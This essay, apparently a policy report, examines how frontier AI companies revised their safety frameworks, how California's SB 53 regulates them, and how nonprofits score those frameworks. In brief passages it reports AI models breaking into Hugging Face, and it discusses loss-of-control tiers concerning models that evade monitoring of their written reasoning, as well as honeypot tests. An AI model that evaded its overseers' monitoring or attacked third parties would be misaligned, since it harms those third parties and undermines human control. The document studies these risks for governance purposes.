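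Anthropic also dropped a commitment to protect less dangerous models against distillation, in which someone trains a copy on a model's outputs. It listed this change under clarified threat models, a heading that understates the removal of a commitment. However, it added a threshold for AI research, which the first policy lacked, and introduced Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports, with internal critics and outside experts to comment on the assessments. These additions are process steps, but they gave the people deciding on a release more information than a test score would.

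### Two small changes in the spring of 2025

On 31 March 2025, in version 2.1 of its safety framework, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. Less than two months later, it applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. The old commitment would probably have required it to have defined the ASL-4 tests by then.

The stated reason was that dangerous abilities do not all emerge together, which is true, since a model can be good at research and poor at biology. Anthropic also did part of the promised work by defining two higher thresholds, one for state weapons programmes and one for dramatic acceleration of research. But it didn't say what safeguards ASL-4 would involve, and in version 2.2 it wrote that it planned to add this "in a future update". Each postponement was reasonable by itself, but in the next update, version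 3.0, Anthropic removed the ASL-4 requirement altogether without ever having defined the safeguards.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy excluded protection against sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard, days before the ASL-3 safeguards took effect. Anthropic called this a "minor revision" to a footnote, but it substantially narrowed the standard. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers a standard that includes such insiders unrealistic, but thinks Anthropic probably met the looser one even without its main new security measure, a limit on how much data can leave its network.

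So Anthropic replaced a standard it could not meet with one it would probably have met anyway. Of all the revisions, this one looks most like changing the rule to match what the company was already doing. The old requirement was about to take effect, and outsiders could not have checked Anthropic's security against either wording. Still, Anthropic did build the limit on outgoing data, which a company that cared only about meeting the revised standard would not have done.

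### How the pause commitment ended

Anthropic's promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards was always somewhat conditional. When METR proposed such policies in 2023, it suggested letting a developer continue scaling if its rivals were moving ahead quickly, provided it told its employees, its board and state authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy had only a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened this considerably, allowing Anthropic to lower its own safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also have to make the case for regulation to the US government. This change made the pause commitment much weaker in October 2024,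 sixteen months before Anthropic dropped it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) reversed the company's default on safeguards. As GovAI describes it, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not keep up. It now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. Much of METR's escape clause has become ordinary procedure. If a Risk Report finds that the whole industry is imposing a high risk, and Anthropic wants to go ahead because its own contribution is relatively small, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The report must also describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

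GovAI stresses that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. It mostly gave up commitments to future safeguards, such as defences against theft by states, but it also dropped some current ones. Anthropic no longer promised a written case on misalignment once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job. It also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its risk categories and dropped a commitment to test models for cyber operations. It didn't explain these removals, so GovAI can only guess that the company no longer thought such risks likely to be catastrophic. Five months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which makes it harder to accept that Anthropic dropped the cyber testing commitment without explanation.

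### The case for flexible commitments

Anthropic's official explanation is partly that it could not show whether the risk from biological weapons was low or high. Its announcement of version 3.0 adds that more powerful models are already available by the time a long laboratory study finishes. The company had also hoped that crossing a threshold would provide evidence strong enough to persuade governments to act, but it had not.

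Anthropic also doubted that one company could meet the higher standards. The research organisation RAND describes its strongest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would go against the policy's intent. Defining them that way would have been box-ticking, and almost nobody outside the company would have noticed.

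The remaining argument is about competition. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, telling *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". If only the careful developers stop, the careless ones set the pace. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet.

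Karnofsky goes further and denies that a voluntary pause was ever a main purpose of these policies. He says the aims were to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. A promise to pause serves none of these aims well if the people who must carry it out think it is unreasonable. They will tend to follow the letter of the rule and forget its purpose, and safety staff will spend their time on compliance instead of whatever matters most.

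Karnofsky's best example is security at Anthropic. The ASL-3 standard led the company to concentrate on protecting its model weights and on a few prominent measures. Karnofsky worries that it therefore neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected against a wider range of attacks. Preparing for ASL-4 was worse, because the goals were so distant that the company could either try measures that were unlikely to work or make ordinary improvements and hope the requirement never took effect.

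The argument about candour rests partly on a change in what the documents must establish. Under the old policy, every assessment had to end by showing that the model was below a threshold or that the safeguards were good enough, whereas a Risk Report only has to state how large the risk is.

Karnofsky also has some evidence that publishing changes behaviour. After Anthropic wrote its ASL-3 safeguards report in 2025, staff discussing exemptions from its classifiers often objected that they would have to explain the change in the next update. The report made it awkward to relax the safeguards quietly, although it did not forbid anything.

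Karnofsky also thinks a goal can be effective without a heavy penalty. A runner who tries for a personal best will probably go faster than one who tries for a world record. The Roadmap gives this some support, though its goals vary in quality. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would meet its goal on breaking its own safeguards, and it succeeded. Another early goal was to *launch* ambitious security projects, which the company could do without improving security. Once it had launched them, it replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

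GovAI's researchers disliked the revision at first but came round to it. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and actually pause, keep it and later use the escape clause, or drop it openly. They thought that the company was unlikely to pause and that the escape clause would have given it a reason to understate how much risk it was adding, so they considered dropping the promise openly the most honest choice. They still criticised Anthropic for having let people believe that the promise was binding, and Karnofsky agrees that the company was responsible for that impression.

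### A duty to publish does not make the report good

Karnofsky concedes that Version 3.0 requires Risk Reports and Roadmaps but "doesn't force us to make either one good." He hopes that readers will compare what companies publish, and that a good report from Anthropic will embarrass other companies into matching it.

That mechanism depends on having explanations to compare, but GovAI wrote in early 2026 that no frontier company other than Anthropic explained its decisions to proceed in a structured way. Readers also need to see the important parts, and Anthropic decides what to redact. Outside review is compulsory only under narrow conditions. Karnofsky would ideally have set the threshold for requiring it somewhat lower, and says it is this high partly because of a lack of time.

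Companies can also meet the new duties in letter but not in spirit. A Risk Report has a deadline and a list of required contents, and staff who regard it as a nuisance can satisfy both without thinking hard. Shallow work can be easier for an expert to spot in a report than in a test, because a shallow test may still produce a respectable score. This advantage gets smaller as more of the report is redacted.

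GovAI also argues that a pause would show everyone that Anthropic thinks the danger is serious, whereas the public is much less likely to react if Anthropic publishes a report saying that the risk is unacceptable and then releases the model anyway.

Much of the disagreement is about what kind of company the policy is for. Karnofsky thinks such policies work mainly where some people inside already take the risk seriously, and that nobody knows enough to write rules that would improve a company where no one does. Where some people do, flexibility helps good staff act sensibly. But outsiders want commitments largely because they can't be sure which kind of company they are dealing with, or whether a change of leadership or a bad year will change it. A fixed rule is a form of insurance against this uncertainty, and its value doesn't depend on how well the current staff behave.

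Anthropic could have kept more of this insurance with little sacrifice. GovAI suggests setting a minimum level of staff or spending for the Roadmap's goals, and requiring board approval before the company deploys models above a certain capability. Neither measure would have forced Anthropic to fall behind its rivals. The competition argument explains why the company dropped an open-ended promise to pause, but not why it replaced that promise with so little that could bind it.

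### Was the old promise about to bind?

In February 2026 Anthropic said it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels". Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for a year, and argues that waiting until the last moment would have looked far worse. He is probably right, and the long preparation counts against the idea that a particular model forced the decision. It also means that Anthropic foresaw that the old commitment would take effect and changed the policy in time to avoid it.

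The promise would soon have applied. Anthropic's declaration of November 2026 concerned much the same ability for which version 2.2 had required security against theft by states. The wording of the threshold has changed since version 2.2, and the company might have used its escape clause. But on a plain reading, the old policy would have blocked its next generation of models until it had those defences, and Karnofsky thought putting them in place might require a pause of years.

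The actual delay was much shorter. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the main purpose was to gain time to secure the weights and improve alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

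This is the best evidence so far for flexible commitments, because no clause appears to have required the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, Anthropic gave up about half of it. Anthropic also made staff transfers that are hard to explain as publicity. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that it had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models.

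The delay also weakens part of Karnofsky's case. In February, Karnofsky expected a unilateral pause to make Anthropic look deluded and to help its rivals raise money and recruit. When Anthropic announced its delay, its shares rose by roughly 7%. A one-day movement in a newly listed stock has many possible causes, and six weeks is much shorter than a pause of years. But a modest unilateral delay was evidently possible, and Anthropic could have promised one of similar length in February.

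The main difference from the old policy is how the delay ends. Version 2.2 would have required the company to meet a security standard, though a badly defined one. Nolan reports that the company may now extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Outsiders can't say in advance what would satisfy it, or show afterwards that it resumed too early.

Anthropic also said that when a new model "advances the frontier", it would try waiting 14 days before using the model in research to improve later ones. Amodei wants legislation to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which is more than four times as long. Outsiders could fairly easily check whether Anthropic had waited 14 days if it published the dates, but they would also need to know which models the rule covers.

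Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls such measures first steps "which we hope to formalize over time". Two days after the essay, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as its current policy, which contains no waiting period. For now, the company can abandon the waiting period without a board vote. Amodei also writes that Anthropic believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise is broader than the one the company dropped, but it has no threshold, test or date.

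### Revisions since February have gone both ways

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. In version 3.1, it clarified that it could pause even where no rule required it to. This was already true and did not commit the company to anything, though Anthropic used this freedom in November.

Version 3.2, at the end of April, strengthened the framework. It gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer. A body outside management can therefore start a review that management would prefer to avoid. This partly answers GovAI's complaint that independent review depended on narrow conditions, and no upcoming obligation explains the timing. But the review may be private, so the public might never learn that the Trust requested it.

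In May Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Previously a model crossed it by significantly helping an expert team to build a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19. Now the model must be able to replace expertise that perhaps only hundreds of people have, but the weapon need only be comparable to COVID-19. Because the new threshold requires more ability but less harm, it is hard to say whether it is easier to cross. Anthropic said only that the new wording follows the threat more closely.

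The current text also fixes part of the confusion over Claude Mythos Preview, though the other gaps in the wording remain. The 30-day rule now covers internal models whose risks *significantly exceed* those of every model Anthropic has already analysed publicly, so "significant" refers to the increase in risk.

Anthropic's July revision cut the number of employees with a right to see the full Risk Report. The company's reason, that some details are too sensitive to circulate widely, is plausible for an organisation growing so fast. Yet Anthropic relies on the employees who can see the full report to object if the public version hides too much, and a smaller group provides a weaker check. The same revision requires Anthropic to disclose, in general terms, when it makes redactions. Its previous report had already done so, so the rule did not change what Anthropic was doing, although it will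 make the practice harder to drop quietly later. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the year's changes to the policy, so readers at least do not have to compare versions to find them.

### Other developers made similar changes earlier

OpenAI made a similar change to its framework ten months before Anthropic dropped its promise. Its December 2023 framework let it deploy a model only if it scored the risk remaining after safeguards as medium or lower. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced that score with a judgment that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. It also allowed itself to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

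OpenAI attached conditions to this permission. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and conclude that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. The public acknowledgement is the most useful condition because outsiders can see whether OpenAI has made one. OpenAI judges the others itself, when a competitor has just given it a reason to hurry.

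Google DeepMind moved in the same direction. In its first framework, in May 2024, it said that if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, it would pause further work or take other precautions, such as more precise tests. In February 2025 it described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the industry, and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. That was a year before Anthropic similarly separated its own plans from its recommendations. Google DeepMind also extended its framework in September 2025, adding a threshold for harmful manipulation.

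Meta's original framework, from February 2025, already included a comparison with rivals. It reserved its most severe response, stopping development, for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. If a competitor has already released a model that gives the same help, Meta can argue that its own is not unique.

In July 2026 reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, said companies were "moving the goalposts". The phrase fits version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy better than version 3.0, in which the company openly said it would no longer promise to reach the old goal. It fits the 1% elicitation budget least, because the budget was never a good measure of the danger.

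The clauses about competitors are more concerning together than separately. If each company may relax its safeguards once a rival does, one careless release can loosen the rules at several companies without any of them breaking its framework. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors could strengthen safeguards, but it applies only once Anthropic has strong evidence about all of them. Karnofsky describes these commitments as a signal of intentions and rates both their upsides and their downsides as "pretty low". A company that waits for strong evidence about its competitors before strengthening its safeguards could wait indefinitely, especially if they are waiting too.

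## Does the law test judgment, or only whether a company followed its own document?

A developer can rewrite a voluntary framework whenever its leaders agree, and several have done so. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, makes some of the promises in these frameworks enforceable. But each company still writes its own promises, so it largely decides what the state can hold it to.

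### What SB 53 requires

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework, comply with it and review it every year. The framework has to describe how the company "approaches" ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and the risks of using models internally, but the law sets no minimum for any of them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, says the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which describes an approach to outside assessment without promising any.

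The company must also:

- publish, with each new model, a summary of the risk assessments it made under the framework, their results and the role of outside evaluators (a system card can serve for this);
- publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use;
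- report critical safety incidents within 15 days;
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack unsupervised, or evading control. Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation.

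Nearly all of this concerns whether documents exist and whether the company's conduct matches them. In the bill's findings, legislators wrote that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to the risks, but they did not make due care a duty. A company that writes a poor framework, follows it and describes it honestly has complied.

The ban on misleading statements comes closest to a test of judgment, because it covers statements about the risk itself. Suppose a company tests a model superficially for two weeks and announces that it poses little danger, but the danger proves serious. The company can defend itself if it spoke in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. A court would therefore have to look at what the company knew and how hard it had tried to find out more. The ban also covers documents the law doesn't require,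 such as Anthropic's Risk Reports. But the legally safest response to the ban is to say less about risk.

Enforcement also depends on someone discovering the breach. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement relies on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law's text mostly supports this. The Office of Emergency Services must review companies' incident reports, but it does not have to review their summaries of internal risk, and the public cannot request those summaries. The law does protect safety staff who report violations, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel.

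### New York and Europe

According to Gallagher, New York's RAISE Act similarly requires companies to publish frameworks and follow them, while leaving the content and verification to the companies. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* compared the New York and California laws while they were still bills, and found that New York's gave companies 72 hours to report an incident rather than California's 15 days.

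The European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act, sets a higher minimum. METR (2025) notes that signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. They have to compare a model's risk with set tiers, evaluate whether their safeguards are good enough for that risk, and involve independent outside assessors. These requirements are closer to a review of adequacy than anything in SB 53. OpenAI's legal document reflects the difference. In it, the company promises a remediation plan if it finds it has not adhered to the European Code, but makes no such promise for California.

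### One document for the state and another for the company

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, the first major developer to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, almost five months after the law took effect. Both companies kept their older policies. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, and OpenAI (2026) calls its Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

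| | Older policy | Document for the law |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Regular Risk Reports, a Roadmap of safety goals, outside review in some cases, and delays that depend on competitors | Risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and sabotage and loss of control, with a general approach to safeguards |
| **OpenAI** | High and Critical thresholds with listed safeguards, and a halt to development at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate ones | Risk tiers in three categories, safeguards "as appropriate", and no deployment if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level |
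| **What the state can penalise** | Misleading statements | Misleading statements and failure to comply |

Gallagher considers Anthropic's legal document much thinner than its voluntary policy, because Anthropic attached no binding safeguards to the tiers. OpenAI's new legal document has a similar gap. Its second and third cyber tiers closely follow the voluntary framework's definitions of High and Critical, but OpenAI left out the table of safeguards for those ratings. (Forlini reports that each tier comes with its own mitigations, but the document does not list any by tier.) The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex relied on a row of that table, so a similar complaint would be hard to bring under the new document.

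OpenAI included one requirement that calls for thought. When it accepts a risk, it must record its justification and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, so staff who take this seriously have to work out what would change their minds. But OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable, and it does not promise to publish the record.

Companies have a respectable reason to keep two documents. If missing an ambitious goal could lead to a fine, a company's lawyers will advise against setting one. Anthropic might not have set a goal for attempts to break its own safeguards under that threat. The argument is weaker for basic commitments, such as testing a model before release, which a company should be able to keep every time.

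When Anthropic announced its compliance framework, it wrote that SB 53 ensures companies can't abandon such transparency practices "quietly later once models get more capable". Two months later it dropped its promise to pause, which was in its voluntary policy. Making that policy the legal document would probably not have prevented this, because the law allows a company to change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification, and Anthropic did both.

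### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini reports that the group compared OpenAI's legal document with the system cards for three later releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The group understood the document as a promise to place each new model in one of three risk tiers in each of four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. None of the system cards mentioned a tier, and the group found no assessment of loss of control.

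Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Forlini that under SB 53 "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are", but that companies must then follow those rules.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shares its findings through its system cards and frameworks. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation, while the newer document "explains how those safety and security practices align with specific regulatory requirements". Forlini's article gives no explanation from OpenAI for the missing tiers.

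This reply makes the legal document sound like a guide to the real policy. But OpenAI wrote in the document that "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework" under California law, and the law requires OpenAI to comply with its framework.

OpenAI could make better arguments from its own wording. It promised to estimate risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". It also promised to publish "details" of its assessments in system cards or other reporting, but not specifically tier labels. The full results go into a separate Model Report, so OpenAI may have assigned the tiers there. But OpenAI equates the Model Report with California's transparency report, which the state requires companies to publish with a summary of the results.

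Whether OpenAI omitted a label or an assessment depends on the category.

| Category | Tiers in the legal document | Nearest part of the Preparedness Framework | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | High and Critical, in nearly the same words | Mainly a label |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Three, mostly about biology | Similar thresholds for biological and chemical weapons | Mainly a label |
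| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | A category for AI that improves itself | A conclusion about whether the model could evade control |
| Harmful manipulation | None | None | There was no tier to assign |

The omission hardly matters for cyber offence, because OpenAI had already rated Astra as Critical and adding "Tier 3" would have given readers almost no new information. For harmful manipulation, OpenAI could not have met the requirement as the Midas Project reads it, because OpenAI never defined the tiers. OpenAI might also have a further defence there, since California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include manipulation.

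Loss of control is the serious omission. A model reaches the second tier if it can match an expert on long, complex tasks and reliably evade detection, including by people or systems monitoring its written reasoning. To rule this out for Astra, OpenAI would have had to say whether its monitoring still worked on the model. This mattered for the release because OpenAI was relying on that monitoring to contain Astra.

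OpenAI published related evidence, such as the honeypot tests in which Astra never went after a forbidden target. Those tests measure whether the model tries to misbehave, while the tier depends on whether it could do so without anyone noticing. A model might do well on the tests and still be able to misbehave unnoticed. OpenAI may have settled the question privately, and it had warned that most of these tiers could change substantially. That warning is a good reason to attach caveats to a rating, but a poor reason to publish no conclusion, because SB 53 explicitly counts evading the developer's control as a catastrophic risk.

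The case is an odd example of box-ticking, since a company that cared only about paperwork would have filled in the tiers by adding a table to each system card, which would have taken an afternoon. A more plausible explanation is that the people assessing the models worked from the Preparedness Framework and had little need for the other document, whose updates OpenAI's legal department oversees. If so, the document the state can enforce was not the one guiding decisions about risk, and the problem resembles that of the Nimrod safety case, which few of the aircraft's crews and engineers knew existed.

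### Why a thin document is easier to obey

SB 53 gives a company a reason to promise little. Suppose a careful company keeps each of its promises with probability 0.98, and that breaches are independent. The chance of at least one breach is about 10% with five promises (1 − 0.98⁵) and about 55% with 40 (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). The company with 40 promises is far more likely to break the law, even if the extra promises make its models safer.

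Gallagher argues that outside auditing alone would not fix this, because Anthropic designed its compliance framework to be easy to satisfy and an auditor would probably find that the company had followed it.

The fine is too small to explain much. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026, so the maximum penalty equals about 26 minutes of revenue. Even if the state counted every missing tier as a separate violation, OpenAI would owe at most $9 million for three models in the three categories that have tiers. Companies probably worry more about an investigation and the publicity, and a thin document makes those easier to avoid too.

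The obvious remedy is for the state to write minimum standards. The usual objection, for which there is good evidence, is that they would soon be out of date. Anthropic's best tests of automated research became too easy within a few months, so a statute that named them would now require companies to run useless tests. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes SB 53 as a flexible framework that companies can fill in as they establish best practices.

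SB 53 also contains fixed definitions, and one of them failed within seven months. Most kinds of critical safety incident require an injury, a death or a realised catastrophe. A model deceiving its developer to subvert its controls can also qualify, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the state concluded that the incident did not meet the threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

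But definitions of ordinary terms go out of date more slowly than tests. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. That definition would help with the argument over Claude Mythos Preview. A rule requiring companies to publish a conclusion for every risk they name, or say why they can't, would also go out of date slowly. It would not guarantee a good assessment, but it would have exposed the gap in OpenAI's system cards.

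Gallagher also points to a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, in which the government would define the outcomes it wants and license private bodies to develop ways of achieving them. Those bodies could update a test without waiting for a legislature. But they would compete for business from the companies they regulate, so the government would have to watch for leniency.

### Proposals to strengthen the law

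*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study published on 10 November 2026 with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends the basic design of SB 53. Acting too early may lock in ineffective rules, while waiting may expose people to serious risks. The law is meant to produce evidence in the meantime by trusting companies to design their own practices and giving government bodies the power to check their claims.

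The study concludes that California will need to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. The first need is the most relevant to testing judgment, because an official with a checklist can see that a tier is missing, but it takes technical skill and access to the model to tell whether a company's argument about loss of control is sound. Ziosi and the other writers had close ties to the field they studied. One has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and Dean Ball, an adviser to the study, has joined OpenAI.

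*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, became the first major developer to call for changes to it. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

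The change would fill a gap, and OpenAI deserves some credit for supporting a duty that would have applied to its own recent incident. However, OpenAI was already introducing similar monitoring for Astra, so the change would have added little to its burden. The proposals Constantin reports contain no minimum standard for frameworks and no outside check on them.

Anthropic (2026) had made a proposal in June that went further. Developers would have to test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, show how they had reduced them, and answer to a government agency that could act on the results. The agency could reject a poor assessment even if the company had followed its framework perfectly, but much would depend on whether the agency had the staff to recognise a poor assessment.

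### Enforcement so far

No penalty under SB 53 appears to be public as of early December 2026. The state has acted against OpenAI by another route. The California Attorney General's Office opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August and served the company with a subpoena on 29 September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

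In November the office sued. The caption of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. The choice makes sense because SB 53 provides only for fines against developers, and the state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices.

The older laws also allow the state to challenge OpenAI's judgment more directly. The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. In California, an interference is a public nuisance only if it is substantial and unreasonable, so OpenAI could lose this claim even if it had followed its framework exactly. The allegations are unproven, and the suit came four months after the attack, whereas a framework is supposed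 to lead a company to reconsider such a test before running it.

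## What do outside ratings of the frameworks measure?

California can fine a company for departing from its framework, but SB 53 doesn't require any official to decide whether the framework is good. Several nonprofits now grade the frameworks publicly. They mostly grade what companies have written and disclosed, so their ratings are much more informative about what companies have promised than about how good the companies' judgment is.

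*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, an early method from researchers at GovAI, was written when only four companies had published a framework. It proposes seven criteria, each graded from A to F and divided into indicators, of which there are 21 in total. Two criteria cover effectiveness: whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, and whether it allows for error. Three cover adherence: whether the commitments are feasible, whether the company is likely to comply, and whether the staff responsible have enough resources and independence. The other two cover assurance, meaning whether outsiders can understand the framework and check it.

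Under this scheme, a company that wrote an excellent framework but ignored it would get good grades for effectiveness and bad ones for adherence. But the researchers graded only invented examples. Adherence is hard to judge without access to a company's staff and confidential documents, which later raters have mostly lacked.

### How SaferAI scores a framework

The most detailed ratings come from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, which they adapted from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The figures here are from their revised version of March 2026. (SaferAI has since updated its online ratings.)

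The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- **Risk identification:** does the company cover the known dangers, look for unknown ones, and work out how each could lead to harm?
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** does it say how much risk it will accept, and turn that into thresholds for dangerous abilities and for safeguards?
- **Risk treatment:** does it describe its safeguards precisely, and keep checking that they work?
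- **Risk governance:** who makes the decisions, who can challenge them, and who audits them?

The raters compare each framework with a checklist for each criterion and choose one of seven scores: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. They give less credit when a framework says a company "may" do something than when it says the company "will". One researcher first scored three of the dimensions and another scored governance, then two more reviewed all the scores. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, the raters published their reasons and the passages they relied on.

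### One criterion, two companies

One of the 65 criteria covers how often a company repeats its tests. For full marks, the company needs a process for regular testing, a schedule based on both elapsed time and growth in computing power, and clear reasons for the schedule.

Anthropic scored 100% because version 2.2 of its policy had one trigger based on compute and another based on time. OpenAI scored 0% because the raters found no schedule in its Preparedness Framework.

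This criterion makes up 25% of the score for monitoring dangerous abilities. That score is 40% of the score for monitoring as a whole, which is half of risk treatment, which is a quarter of the total. The criterion's share of the total is therefore

0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.0125, or 1.25%.

Raising a framework's score on test frequency from 0 to 100% adds 1.25 percentage points to its overall score. Anthropic's total was 34% and OpenAI's was 33%. OpenAI could have matched Anthropic, and probably slightly passed it, by adding a few sentences about timing, without changing how it tested its models.

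OpenAI scored 90% and Anthropic 75% on a neighbouring criterion, whether testers try as hard as a real attacker would. This criterion is arguably the more important of the two, but OpenAI's lead on it was worth only about 0.2 points of the total.

Anthropic's full marks also look odd given its complaint that an earlier schedule favored frequent tests over thorough ones. The checklist for test frequency doesn't distinguish thorough tests from hurried ones. The elicitation criterion comes closer to doing so, but it too relies on what the company has written about its methods.

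### What the companies scored

Totals ranged from 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%. The raters chose an aspirational standard, based on industries with decades of practice, so a score of 34% doesn't mean Anthropic is a third of the way to being safe.

They also calculated that a company would score 51% if it copied the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion. The potential gain was largest in governance, where the median was 20% and the best provisions together would earn 75%. Companies can borrow risk committees and internal auditors from banking. In risk analysis, the best provisions together would earn only 28%, probably because nobody yet has good methods for measuring these risks.

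Several criteria produced scores at or close to zero for everyone:

- No company scored above 10% for committing, before release, to look for kinds of risk that it had not already listed.
- None stated the risk it would accept as a probability combined with an amount of harm, such as less than a 1% chance per year of $500 million in damage.
- None promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

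The gap on unknown risks bears most directly on box-ticking, because a company can work through a list of known dangers mechanically but can't search for unknown ones that way. A company that scores zero may still be searching. Anthropic published research in 2022 on open-ended attempts to make its models misbehave, but the raters gave no credit for it because the company's framework didn't mention the practice and they couldn't tell whether it had continued. OpenAI's first framework included a programme for finding new categories of risk. OpenAI later removed it from the text and scored zero, which lowered its total by at most five points.

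Scores also fell when companies revised their wording. In August 2025 xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, so it lost points for outside verification, among other things. Google DeepMind lost points for replacing a threshold of roughly double the 2020–2024 rate of research progress with "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and for no longer naming the three internal councils that oversaw its framework. The vaguer threshold makes Google DeepMind harder to hold to account, but the councils may still be meeting as before. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company can simplify its public text while strengthening its internal practice.

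Anthropic's score is more seriously out of date, because it applies to version 2.2 and so includes credit for a commitment to pause training that the company dropped in February 2026.

### The AI Safety Index

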